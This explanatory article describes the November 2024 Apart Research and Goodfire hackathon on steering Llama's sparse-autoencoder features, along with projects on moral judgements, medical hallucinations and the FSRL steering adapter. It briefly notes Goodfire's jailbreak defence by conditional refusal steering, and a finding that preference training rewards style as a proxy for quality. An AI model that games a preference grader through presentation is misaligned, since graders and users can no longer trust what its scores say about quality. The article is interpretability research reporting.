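# The Apart Research and Goodfire "Reprogramming AI Models" hackathon, November 2024

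## The hackathon weekend and the steering tool behind it

"Reprogramming AI Models" was a hackathon on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and Goodfire, an interpretability startup, held it from Friday 22 to Monday 25 November 2024. Participants used Goodfire's programming interface (API) to look up concepts that a language model had learned, called features, and turn them up or down while the model was writing. The models came from Meta's Llama family, whose weights are public. Teams took part online or at local sites, and each had to write a short research paper on its project.

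The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) hosted a local site in Groningen, in the Netherlands, and provided food all weekend. On its event page, *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, AISIG wrote that participants could win up to $2,000 in prizes, which could mean the top prize or the total. AISIG billed two people as "experts" but named no judges. Neel Nanda had created TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of language models. Tom McGrath had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and was by then Goodfire's chief scientist.

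The sprint, as Apart calls such a weekend, had three themes. Feature research meant finding features, changing them and measuring the effect. A team might look for the features that are active when Llama tells a joke, suppress them, and count how many jokes are left. Tooling meant software for finding and testing features, such as a script to check whether a feature labelled "whales" responds to texts about whales. Visualisation covered dashboards and other displays. Goodfire's *Latent Explorer*, a notebook in the company's documentation, shows what a visualisation project could look like. It starts from a whale feature and draws the features around it as a scatter plot.

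Apart uses its sprints to find new researchers as much as to produce results. Anyone can join for a weekend without leaving a job, and Apart invites teams with promising reports into longer programmes of supervised research. Apart reported that by early 2026 its 55 events had drawn more than 6,000 participants and led to 22 peer-reviewed papers. Outside organisations can also commission a sprint, and this one let people outside Goodfire try its tools.

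Goodfire was less than a year old at the time. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and it makes tools for reading and changing the insides of AI models. It was valued at $1.25 billion after a funding round in February 2026, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with McGrath and the chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that by November 2026 OpenAI had explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. In the autumn of 2024 Goodfire had one public product, a research preview released on 25 September that let people chat with Llama 3 8B and adjust its features on screen.

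### From neurons to features

Llama 3 8B splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 32 layers. At each layer it computes a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. This list, called the activation, contains the information the model has computed about the text so far.

Many neurons, the units of a network that each output one number, are hard to assign a single meaning because they respond to several things that seem to have nothing in common. A well-known neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responds to both cars and cats. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the technical post behind the September preview, gives the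 same explanation but acknowledges that there was little evidence for it beyond toy models.

Goodfire researchers have since come to doubt part of this. Nick Cammarata re-examined the car-and-cat neuron and argued that it responds to a V shape that cars and cats share, so researchers had misread a fairly simple unit. The news story *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises firmer evidence from a separate Goodfire post on language models. Cutting the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction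 error by only 2.9%, and most neurons fired in one kind of context for one reason. The tool used at the November 2024 sprint predates this work and assumed that neurons were the wrong unit.

Its substitute was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An SAE rewrites an activation x as a long list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

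f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, meaning the pattern of numbers that the feature contributes to the activation when it is on. Training looks for weights that keep this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖f‖₁

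The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The other term is the sum of all the feature values multiplied by a constant β. Every active feature increases the loss, so training favours solutions that use few of them. Goodfire published the same formulas for its Llama 3 8B SAE, with h in place of f. It did not use newer designs, which change the ReLU step, partly because it had doubts about features that fire very often and partly to release the preview sooner.

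In a toy example, the activation has only two numbers, x = (3.0, 1.2), and there are three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder measures how far x points along each direction and subtracts 0.2, which gives 2.8, 1.0 and −2.96. ReLU changes the negative value to 0, so f = (2.8, 1.0, 0). With no decoder offset, the rebuilt activation is (2.8, 1.0), which is 0.2 less than x in each place.

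The real SAE differs mostly in scale. It reads the activation at layer 19. Feature numbers in Goodfire's notebooks run up to at least 65,042, which would fit a total of 65,536, or sixteen features for every number in the activation. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives an average of 91 active features at a time for the closely related SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. According to McGrath (2024), in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, most features in a good SAE fire on roughly one token in a thousand, and much rarer features often never fire or respond badly to steering.

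Goodfire trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. SAEs trained on web text also had interesting features, but these carried over less well to chat. Goodfire guessed that many of the features that determine how a model will answer occur on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak, which ordinary web pages lack.

An SAE yields numbered features without names. To label them, Goodfire collected passages on which a feature was weakly or strongly active and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, what the passages had in common. Goodfire then tested each label by having a model use it to tell text that activated the feature from text that did not. The labels were least reliable for many of the most influential features. These often activate on punctuation or turn markers, and Claude tended to describe the punctuation and miss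 the information the model was storing there. Even a good label only describes when a feature is active, and the labelling procedure did not test what happens when somebody turns the feature up.

### Turning a feature up or down

In its general form, feature steering adds a multiple of one feature's direction d to the activation:

x̃ = x + c·d

The number c is the steering coefficient. Raising the third feature of the toy SAE from 0 to 2 moves the activation from (3.0, 1.2) to (3.0 − 1.2, 1.2 − 1.6) = (1.8, −0.4). All later layers then compute from the changed activation, and the model's weights do not change.

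Goodfire's method took a few more steps. It ran the SAE, changed the chosen value in f, decoded the result, and added back the part of x that the SAE had failed to rebuild, here (0.2, 0.2). The result is the same as with the short formula because the decoder only multiplies and adds. An SAE misses part of every activation, so without the last step the model would lose that part whenever anyone steered it. In the preview, Goodfire let users set a feature anywhere between the largest value it had seen for that feature and the negative of that value. The encoder never outputs a negative number, so a negative setting goes beyond switching the feature off and pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

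Goodfire already knew in September that some features steered the model reliably while others that looked similar had little or no effect. It conjectured that the model builds some concepts across several layers, so an SAE at layer 19 captures only part of them. Suppressing a behaviour was also harder than encouraging one, because the SAE often had several near-duplicate features for the same concept. Raising one of these was usually enough to encourage the behaviour, but blocking it frequently required pushing several below zero.

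On 20 November, two days before the sprint, Goodfire's Eric Ho explained why a developer might use steering as well as prompts in the company's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Ho argued that a prompt tries to activate certain features indirectly, while steering sets them directly and by degrees. Ho showed that the average length of responses changes with the strength of a "conciseness" feature. Compared with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, steering needs no dataset and takes minutes, though it cannot give the model knowledge that it lacks. Goodfire was explaining its own product, and the case for steering over prompting is weaker than the case for steering over fine-tuning, because a developer can ask for an answer of fifty words. Ho offered steering only as a supplement to prompts where they fall short.

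### A session with the API

A quickstart notebook from Goodfire shows the software available to participants. It uses version 0.2.11 with Llama 3 8B, and a timestamp in its output shows that it was run on 21 November, the day before the sprint began.

The user started a session by typing a description, such as "pirate", and the API returned the features with the closest labels. The top result for "pirate" was "Pirate-related language and themes", and lower results included "Mischievous behavior and troublemaking" and a feature for mentions of rum. The user could also supply two versions of a conversation, one with the unwanted behaviour and one with the wanted behaviour, and the API returned the features that distinguished them. Goodfire found that this method alone returned many irrelevant features, so the user added a short description, which the API used to re-sort the list. Even then,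 an example search for humour returned "The user's turn to speak in a conversation" alongside the joke features.

The user could also inspect which features a given text activated. For an exchange of Spanish greetings, the strongest was a feature for "Hola" that triggers replies in Spanish, at 3.31. Next were a feature for the model's turn to speak in multilingual conversations, at 1.89, and one for "hola mundo" in programming examples, at 1.59. The programming feature was related to the greeting only by a shared word, so a team reading such a list had to decide which features mattered to the behaviour.

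Next the user set a coefficient and generated text. With the pirate feature at 0.8, Llama answered "Hello. How are you?" in pirate talk. With three humour features at −0.4, it answered a request for a joke with a setup and no punchline. Goodfire did not state the unit of these coefficients in the notebook. They are probably fractions of a feature's largest observed value, as in the preview, since the raw values in the notebook are well above 1.

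Users could apply a coefficient in two ways. Pinning held the feature at a fixed value regardless of the text. Nudging was the default, and Goodfire described it in two different ways. The quickstart describes it as shifting a feature's value by a set amount, while *Advanced Functionality*, a companion notebook for the same version, describes it as amplifying the feature where it is already present. These operations differ when a feature's value is zero, because amplifying it then has no effect. The pirate demonstration fits the first description better, since nothing in the user's greeting suggested pirates.

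The quickstart also contains an error that Goodfire doesn't mention. With a joke feature set to 0.5, Llama produced puns about the moon and then gave its distance from Earth as about 2,000 miles. The actual distance is about 239,000 miles. A team that checked the output only for jokes would have counted the run as a success. The steering may not have caused the error, since a model of this size also gets facts wrong without steering, and there is no unsteered answer for comparison.

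The companion notebook also included functions that Goodfire marked as experimental. One made steering conditional, so that the API switched on a pirate feature at 0.5 if a whale feature rose above 0.1. Llama then described squids in its normal voice and whales as a pirate would. Another function listed a feature's nearest neighbours by direction. For whales, these included coral reefs, elephants and swimming safety equipment for children, so closeness in the SAE was at best a rough guide to similarity in meaning.

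### What Ember added in December

The name Ember came a month after the sprint, though people often use it for the tool participants had there. Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 with support for Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Participants had already used its basic operations: search, inspect, set and generate. The main addition for users was Auto Steer, which took a description and chose both the features and the coefficients. In Goodfire's *Quickstart* for a later version, the request "be funny" produced two joke-related features at about 0.69 and 0.41. The same guide advised people setting weights by hand to start at 0.5 to strengthen a feature and −0.3 to weaken one.

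Conditional steering was no longer experimental, and Goodfire used it to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. When features typical of a jailbreak appeared, the system turned up a feature for refusal. Goodfire reported that this drastically increased resistance to prompts from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without reducing performance. Goodfire also used features for classification, and a decision tree built on three of them judged the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy.

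Jeremias Ferrao, who had steered Llama as it played tic-tac-toe during the sprint, later used the 70B model to show what a coefficient does. Ferrao set the coefficient of a feature labelled "formal discussion of knowledge and expertise" to three different values, each time asking for an example of reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward. At 0 the model answered normally. At −0.4 its answer was simple enough for a newcomer, and at 0.4 it was longer and more technical.

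Larger steering coefficients damaged the model's recall of facts. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* gives an example in which the model describes the Andromeda Galaxy at increasing strengths of a pirate feature. Traces of pirate speech appear at 0.4, and the whole style shifts at about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts are still right, but the size of the galaxy is wrong. Many facts are wrong at 1, and all of them are wrong at 1.4. Claude still gave the answers high marks at 1.4 because it was asked to grade them for coherence and piracy, not accuracy. Goodfire did not know how steering harms factual recall.

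In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, published with Ember's launch in December, McGrath said the company had removed features tied to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered both user inputs and model outputs. Goodfire had already filtered out "a significant portion of harmful features" before the September preview, so the teams in November were very probably searching a reduced set. Figures are available only for the December models. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, including dead features that never fired. Most of the harmful features it removed related to graphic descriptions of crime. The removals would hardly matter to a project on jokes or tic-tac-toe, but a team studying how a model handles dangerous requests could have missed the features it was looking for unless it asked Goodfire for the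 full set, which the company offered to safety researchers.

Goodfire published the SAEs for both Ember models on 10 January 2025. Anyone with enough computing power could then run them without the API, which Goodfire has since retired.

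## What participants built and which projects won

Participants wrote up at least three projects from the sprint. One steered Llama's answers to moral dilemmas and took third place. Another tried to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true) in answers to medical questions. The third was Jeremias Ferrao's tic-tac-toe experiment. Ferrao's paper, *Alignment Does Not Need to Be Opaque*, names the sprint but mentions no prize.

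Only the third-place result has a source. The first- and second-place results, the number of entries and the judges' comments are not established. Apart Research counted 485 reports from 45 hackathons up to November 2025, an average of about eleven per event, though individual events may have differed a lot.

### Steering moral judgements

Sinem Erisken, Pandelis Mouratoglou and a blogger who signs as Boris took third place. Boris (2024) announced the result a week after the sprint in *Utilitarian Decision-Making in Models*, without naming the hackathon. The post's date and subject match this event, and a February follow-up, *Do No Harm?* (2025), traces the work to an Apart hackathon and thanks Goodfire's staff. The follow-up gives detailed results for two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so the Llama 3.3 results came after the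 hackathon.

The team wanted to know how Llama answers moral questions and whether steering changes the answers. It used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-item psychological questionnaire, and the Greatest Good Benchmark, an expanded version for language models. Both separately measure instrumental harm, the acceptance of hurting someone for a greater good, and impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally.

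Llama had to answer with one number, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. The team read off the probability p(k) that the model gave to each number k and took the average:

score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 7·p(7)

A model that gives 60% to answer 2 and 40% to answer 3 scores 2.4. On instrumental harm, both Llama models scored between 2 and 3, while people typically score around 4.

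To steer the models, the team took the ten features that the word "moral" activated most and tried coefficients from −0.5 to 0.5. Goodfire had originally recommended staying within ±0.3. Beyond ±0.5, the models answered with nonsense or with more than a single number. Llama 3.1 was much easier to steer than Llama 3.3, and even in Llama 3.1 fewer features shifted the answers on instrumental harm than on impartial beneficence.

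The team thought this might reflect more robust ethical frameworks in newer models. Another possible explanation is that Llama 3.3 also put more of its probability on a single answer in the team's data, so it could respond just as strongly to steering and still show smaller changes in its score. For example, if steering doubles the odds of answering 4 rather than 2, a model split evenly between those answers moves from an average of 3.0 to 3.33, while a model that started with 95% on the answer 2 moves only from 2.10 to 2.19. Comparing changes in odds would have helped to separate the two explanations.

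One-digit answers can also hide the damage steering does to a model. A reader can spot errors in a longer answer, such as Goodfire's pirate description of Andromeda. But a model limited to one digit may still give one when steering has disrupted it, and the result looks like a change of moral opinion. The team acknowledged that single-token answers may miss much of a model's moral reasoning.

To check whether the pattern came from its choice of features, the team tested a wider set on Llama 3.3. It took ten features for each of six keywords, including "altruism" and "dignity", and removed one duplicate, leaving 59. For every question, it recorded the largest change in score that each feature could cause. Scores again changed less on questions about instrumental harm than on questions about impartial beneficence. The team concluded that Llama 3.3 had deeply embedded principles against causing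 harm.

The team's next experiment, which inverted the questions, weakens that conclusion. One original statement was that it is permissible to manipulate and publicly humiliate someone if this stops them from harming countless innocents. The inverted version was that it is morally necessary to risk the harm rather than manipulate and humiliate the person. If an act is not permissible, refraining from it is necessary, so anyone who rejects the first statement should accept the second.

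The team reversed the scale for inverted questions, so that disagreement counted as acceptance of harm. Llama's score went from low to high on most questions, which means it tended to disagree with both versions. Part of its apparent aversion to harm may be a tendency to reject any statement that recommends something unpleasant. The team suggested that framing might explain more than moral principle does.

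Llama 3.3 was also easier to steer on the inverted questions. It is unclear which features the team used for this comparison. A figure caption lists 59, but its note describes a new search with three keywords suggested by Llama, which would yield 30. If the two sets of features were not the same, that could explain some of the difference.

The result most relevant to other users of the API was that the *Do No Harm?* team found little connection between a feature's label and its effect when steered. Steering one "fairness" feature could shift the answers considerably in one direction, while steering another with a similar label barely changed them. This is consistent with how Goodfire wrote the labels, which did not involve steering. The team reported no runs with features unrelated to morality, such as cooking or punctuation, so it is hard to say whether the moral features had any special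 influence on the answers.

### Steering against medical hallucinations

A team of three asked whether SAE features could show when Llama 3.1 8B was hallucinating about medicine, and whether steering could make these hallucinations less frequent. The team used Goodfire's API and thanked both Apart and Goodfire, so the project very probably belongs to this sprint, although the team called the event a "Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon", which was not the sprint's title.

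The first experiment used Med-HALT, a public set of tests for medical hallucination. Its false confidence test gives the model a multiple-choice question and an answer attributed to a student, and the model has to judge whether the answer is valid. A model that cannot identify the right answer tends to make up reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

The team sorted the questions into those Llama knew and those on which it hallucinated, then sent them to the API and collected the most active features and their values. The team trained four kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart: a support vector machine, a decision tree, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. It used 1,623 records for training, half of them known and half unknown, and kept 406 for testing.

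All four reached an accuracy of around 60%, which the team called insufficient. If the test set was balanced like the training set, guessing would give 50%. With 406 test records, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the features probably carried some information, but far too little for a medical warning system. The labels may have been part of the problem, because a model that guesses whether the student is right will often be correct, and the sorting would then count the question as known.

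One feature that stood out in the decision tree was labelled "The model should not recommend technological or medical interventions" and was active mostly on questions Llama knew the answers to. The team's explanation was that Llama had learned in fine-tuning to avoid medical recommendations, and that this habit is triggered only when the model recognises the medical subject, so an unfamiliar disease would not trigger it. That is plausible, but the team did not test it, for example by checking whether the pattern is missing from a version of Llama without the fine-tuning.

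Steering this feature seemed only to increase hallucinations. A feature can indicate that the model knows something without helping it answer correctly.

The improvement came from another feature, labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures". The unsteered model hallucinated at a rate of 26%, and the team reported a decrease of 6% with the imaging feature set to about 0.2. The team did not say whether the rate fell by six percentage points, to 20%, or by 6% of its original value, to about 24.4%. If the team measured this on its 406 test questions, the first reading means about 24 fewer hallucinations and the second about six.

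Other settings worsened results much more than the best setting improved them. At what the team called low steering factors, the hallucination rate rose to about 75%. The team also wrote that settings up to 0.2 did not affect performance, which contradicts the 75% figure unless "low" meant below zero.

An imaging feature is an odd choice for this purpose, because its label names a topic, and scans have no obvious connection with whether Llama knows the answer to a question about, say, a drug dose. The label might be wrong or incomplete. The team also tried steering several features at several strengths, so the best result will look good partly by luck. It reported no test of the winning setting on new questions, so the true improvement is probably smaller than reported and could be zero.

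Steering may instead have changed how readily Llama agreed with the student, without changing its medical knowledge. If the student's answer is a random pick from four options, it is wrong three times out of four, so a model that always rejected it would be wrong 25% of the time and a model that always accepted it would be wrong 75% of the time. These figures are close to the team's baseline of 26% and its worst result of about 75%. On the smaller reading of the 6%, even the best setting did hardly better than a model that rejects everything. The team did not report how often Llama agreed with the student at each setting, which would show whether steering had this effect.

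Half of the training records counted as hallucinated, so an unsteered model should hallucinate on about half of them, though the team reported a rate of 26%. The team may have balanced the training records on purpose and measured steering on a different sample, but it did not explain the difference in its account.

The team called its gains modest and warned that steering might make the model worse at other tasks, an effect it had not measured. It also did not report how well a plain instruction to admit uncertainty would have worked. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, one of its members later compared steering with prompting on general requests such as "be professional."

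### Searching for features that mark unknown diseases

The team's other analysis followed a 2024 study by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, which examined Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Ferrando's group had used questions on subjects such as films and sport to find features that were active almost only when the model did not know what it was being asked about. A feature like that would be valuable in medicine, because software could monitor it and stop the model from answering when it became active.

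The medical team took disease names and descriptions from the Human Disease Ontology, a reference database, and prepared two questions with correct answers for each disease. Llama answered them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. The team counted a disease's two questions as known if both answers were acceptable and as unknown if both were unacceptable, and it dropped diseases on which Llama got one right and one wrong. This left 2,436 known and 2,836 unknown questions, a cleaner division than in the first experiment because one lucky guess was no longer enough for a question to count as known.

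The API returned the 100 most active features for each question. This gave 5,955 different features across the known questions and 6,839 across the unknown ones. The team then calculated how often each feature appeared in each group. An ideal warning feature would appear on nearly all the unknown questions and almost none of the known ones.

No feature came close to that. Some appeared more often on unknown questions, but none reliably enough to signal a hallucination. The team may have missed some evidence by cutting the list off at 100, since weakly active features would not have been included.

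The nearest candidates did have fitting labels. For questions about diseases, the widely active feature most exclusive to the unknown group was "The assistant needs clarification". When the team submitted only disease names, it was "Nonsensical or potentially harmful input requiring clarification or rejection". Similar features appeared for diseases taken from Wikidata, an open database.

The features stood out most clearly when the team asked about diseases that do not exist. That is encouraging, but an invented disease is an easier case than a real one that the model has only partly learned about. A feature that responds to strange input could activate on an invented name without carrying any information about the limits of Llama's knowledge. Such a feature might not activate for a patient with a real but obscure illness.

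Another feature, for explanations of rare genetic disorders, was also more common on unknown questions. This surprised the team at first, because calling a disease rare seems to require knowing something about it. The team suggested that Llama could recognize from the question that the disease was genetic but had few facts about it, or that two questions were too few to measure the model's knowledge. The first explanation seems sufficient. Rare diseases appear in fewer texts, so models tend to learn less about them, and a feature for the topic will correlate with lack of knowledge even if it doesn't encode that lack.

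The team offered several reasons why its results were less clear than those of Ferrando and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B has four times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B and may have learned a little about many more diseases, which would make known and unknown diseases harder to tell apart. The team supported this with scores of 6.15% for Llama and 3.24% for Gemma on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. That is weak evidence, since both scores are low and GPQA covers physics and chemistry as well as biology. The team also thought Goodfire had optimised its SAE for other tasks, which is reasonable because Goodfire trained it on chatbot conversations.

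Its remaining explanation was that Goodfire provided an SAE only for layer 19, while Ferrando and colleagues had searched several layers. If the information about what a model knows is clearest at another layer, nobody using the API could have found it there. But the medical team changed the model, the SAE, the subject and the number of layers at once, so its results cannot show which change mattered. Running Ferrando and colleagues' original questions on films and sport through Goodfire's API would have been a good first step, because it would have kept the subject the same.

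## From a tic-tac-toe experiment to a paper on preference training

The moral and medical teams picked features and tried out coefficients by hand. Jeremias Ferrao used a second neural network to do both, because of a practical problem with SAEs. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its activations, so an SAE trained on the old activations may no longer fit, and training a new one after every round of fine-tuning takes a lot of compute.

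Ferrao trained a small separate network, the "Steerer", to set the coefficients of SAE features. Because Llama's own weights don't change, the SAE stays valid, and anyone can look up which features the Steerer raised or lowered. Ferrao called the method Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL).

### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Llama 3.1 8B played tic-tac-toe against a program that never makes a mistake, so the best possible result was a draw. It played second, which is the harder side.

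On each turn, the Steerer received the board and output 20 numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, one coefficient for each of 20 features. Ferrao had chosen these features for their link to the digits 1 to 9, which Llama used to name the squares. Llama then wrote its move with those features steered. The Steerer gained 10 points for an optimal move and lost 2 for a weaker legal move, 5 for an illegal move and 10 for text with no readable move.

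Ferrao trained the Steerer with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. One network proposes actions, others estimate the reward those actions will bring, and a bonus for variety keeps the first network from settling on a strategy too early. Training took about 200,000 steps. Each step needed a call to Goodfire's servers, so Ferrao ran 12 copies of the game in parallel to save time. The Steerer got no information about how a small change in a coefficient would affect Llama's output, so it had to learn from the points alone.

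Llama then played 500 games with the Steerer and 500 without it. According to *Alignment Does Not Need to Be Opaque*, Llama drew 12.8% of its games without the Steerer and 19.2% with it, or 64 and 96 games. Ferrao described this as a 50% improvement. It is also a gain of 6.4 percentage points, and Llama still lost four out of five games with the Steerer.

Ferrao reported that the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Fisher's exact test on 64 and 96 draws supports this, with a p-value of about 0.008. The gain is plausibly between about 2 and 11 percentage points. But the test only accounts for chance variation between games. Ferrao reported results for one trained Steerer, and another training run could have produced a better or worse one.

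If Llama made three invalid moves in a row, the program played a random move for it. The rate was 17.7% without the Steerer and 19.6% with it, a difference that Ferrao found insignificant. Since 17.7% of 500 is 88.5, the rate can't be a share of games and is probably a share of moves. The second player makes at most four moves in a game, or 2,000 in 500 games. Even with that many moves, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight, so Ferrao's conclusion looks right. Llama played poorly in both versions. If almost one move in five was random, more than half of the games that filled the board probably included at least one random move.

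### Whether the Steerer was transparent

Ferrao cared less about the draws than about being able to see how the Steerer achieved them. The evidence that this was possible comes from a single board, where square 7 was the only move that did not lose and the Steerer had strongly raised a feature for the number seven. The other four of its five most-steered features had no clear link to the position, and Ferrao acknowledged that the process was not completely interpretable.

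A result from one board is weak evidence, because a Steerer choosing at random among features for nine digits would rank the right digit first about one time in nine. Ferrao also wrote that the method could show the Steerer suppressing features linked to rule violations, but this Steerer controlled only features linked to digits.

Even if the top feature always matched the best square, this might reveal little about Llama. The Steerer received the whole board and earned points for optimal moves, so it could have learned to play tic-tac-toe itself and used the digit features to push Llama towards the right answer. In that case, the low draw rate would mean that coefficients of up to 0.2 gave the Steerer only weak control over the digit Llama wrote.

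Ferrao did not report a few simple comparisons that would have helped. Random coefficients in the same range would have shown whether any disturbance changes the number of draws. A prompt that listed the free squares might have prevented many illegal moves without steering, and letting the Steerer choose squares directly would have shown how well it could play alone.

Ferrao considered the hand-picked features the main limitation, because in most tasks nobody knows in advance which features matter. As a next step, Ferrao proposed giving the Steerer Llama's internal activations instead of a description of the board, and asked for collaborators.

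### A new adapter for Gemma

Matthijs van der Lende of the University of Groningen, Ilija Lichkovski of AISIG and Clement Neo of Apart Research joined the team. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025), they replaced the Steerer with an adapter that takes the model's activation as input and can steer any of 65,536 features at every token. They also switched from Llama to Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has public SAEs, and from tic-tac-toe to preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce the answers that people or graders prefer.

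The adapter is a single layer. From the activation x it computes one steering value for each feature:

v = sign(W_a x + b_a) · ReLU(|W_a x + b_a| − θ)

W_a and b_a are learned weights and offsets, and θ is a learned threshold for each feature. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw value of 0.8 becomes 0.3, −0.8 becomes −0.3, and 0.2 becomes 0. The adapter can therefore raise a feature, lower it or leave it alone. In the first version of the paper, the steered activation was

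x̃ = x + W_dec v

This is ordinary feature steering with many features at once. The third version adds the steering values to the SAE's own feature values f and replaces any negative result with zero:

x̃ = x + W_dec (ReLU(f + v) − f)

A feature at 1.0 with a steering value of −1.5 now ends at 0 instead of −0.5. The new adapter can therefore lower only the few features that are active on a given token.

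Ferrao and colleagues call the adapter lightweight: it has about 151 million weights, roughly 6% as many as Gemma 2 2B. One pass through the training data took about 50 minutes, compared with an hour and 45 minutes for fine-tuning the whole model. They tried the adapter at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 and got the best result at layer 12.

They also argued theoretically that steering can be as flexible as some fine-tuning. Suppose the next operation in the model multiplies the activation by a weight table W. As long as the same features stay steered, v changes linearly with x, and steering has the same effect as adding a correction to W (plus a constant). The correction can act in at most as many independent directions as there are steered features. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, makes corrections with the same kind of limit, and an earlier proof shows that it can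 turn one model into another of the same design if the corrections are large enough. But that proof may require corrections at every layer, and FSRL makes them at only one. The argument shows that the method is not hopelessly restricted, but training may still fail to find a good solution.

### What the training rewarded

The training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer to each. In the version used here, another AI model had rated the answers, so "preferred" means preferred by that model. The loss, called SimPO, compares the probabilities that Gemma gives to the two answers:

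L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Dividing by the lengths |y_w| and |y_l| gives an average per token, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With the paper's settings, β = 10 and γ = 5, the loss is about 5.0 when the tokens of both answers are equally likely on average, and about 2.6 when those of the preferred answer are 28% more likely.

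The adapter learns from fixed pairs of answers, with no games and no trial and error. "Reinforcement learning" survives mainly in the method's name.

| Model | SimPO loss (lower is better) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unchanged | 6.99 | 55.77 | 53.45 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 61.35 | 4.40 |
| FSRL, first version | 2.60 | 56.17 | 44.05 |
| FSRL, third version | 2.58 | 56.10 | 7.05 |

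Both forms of FSRL achieved most of the reduction in loss that full fine-tuning did. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, neither changed the score by more than the margin of error, about 1.6 points.

The first version presented FSRL as a way to learn preferences while keeping most of the model's mathematical ability, as measured on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the third version's adapter, that advantage is almost gone. The team had switched to a different SAE and added the rule against negative values, so it is unclear which change caused the loss. The number of features steered per token also fell, from about 360 to 95. The team attributes this to the new rule, but the new SAE could have contributed.

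The first version also reported results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Full fine-tuning raised the score from 30 to 50, and FSRL raised it to 34. The starting score is suspiciously low, since *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) measured 52 for the same model without steering. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge may have come from Gemma learning to answer in the test's format.

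Another comparison supports letting the steering depend on the text. The team averaged the difference between activations for preferred and rejected answers and added that average at every token. The best loss with this fixed steering was 5.39, still worse than having no preference between the two answers. The comparison somewhat favours FSRL, because the team trained its adapter directly on the loss but computed the fixed vector only by averaging over examples.

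### A low loss and unreadable answers

The third version includes answers from the steered model, and they are much worse than one would expect from the loss. Asked about actors who began on Broadway, Gemma ran its words together ("Here'sanextensivelist"), scattered formatting marks through the text and switched into other scripts. Its answers about state names and 1920s music were similar. The same five features were steered most strongly for all three prompts, and their labels included legal proceedings and mathematical notation. Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the adapter made the text less preferable than the original model's.

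The loss makes this possible because it only measures the gap in likelihood between two answers that someone else wrote. Training can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The formula doesn't require Gemma to write readable text of its own. The missing spaces may also explain part of the fall on GSM8K, since a model that can't separate its words may fail a mathematics test even if it can still do the arithmetic.

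*DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, also steers SAE features according to the prompt to get preferred answers, using the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models among others. But it reports better scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and competitive results on AlpacaEval, where an AI grader compares models' answers.

### Style features and alignment features

The paper's main finding is about which kinds of features the adapter relied on. The team used the language model DeepSeek V3 to mark feature labels related to alignment, such as honesty, ethics and refusal, and separately those related to style, such as punctuation, layout and tone. The team then switched off the adapter's steering for one group at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

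In the first version, switching off 15,391 style features raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.21, while switching off 11,143 alignment features raised it only to 2.88. The effect per feature was about four times as large for style. The team concluded that preference training treats good presentation as a stand-in for quality.

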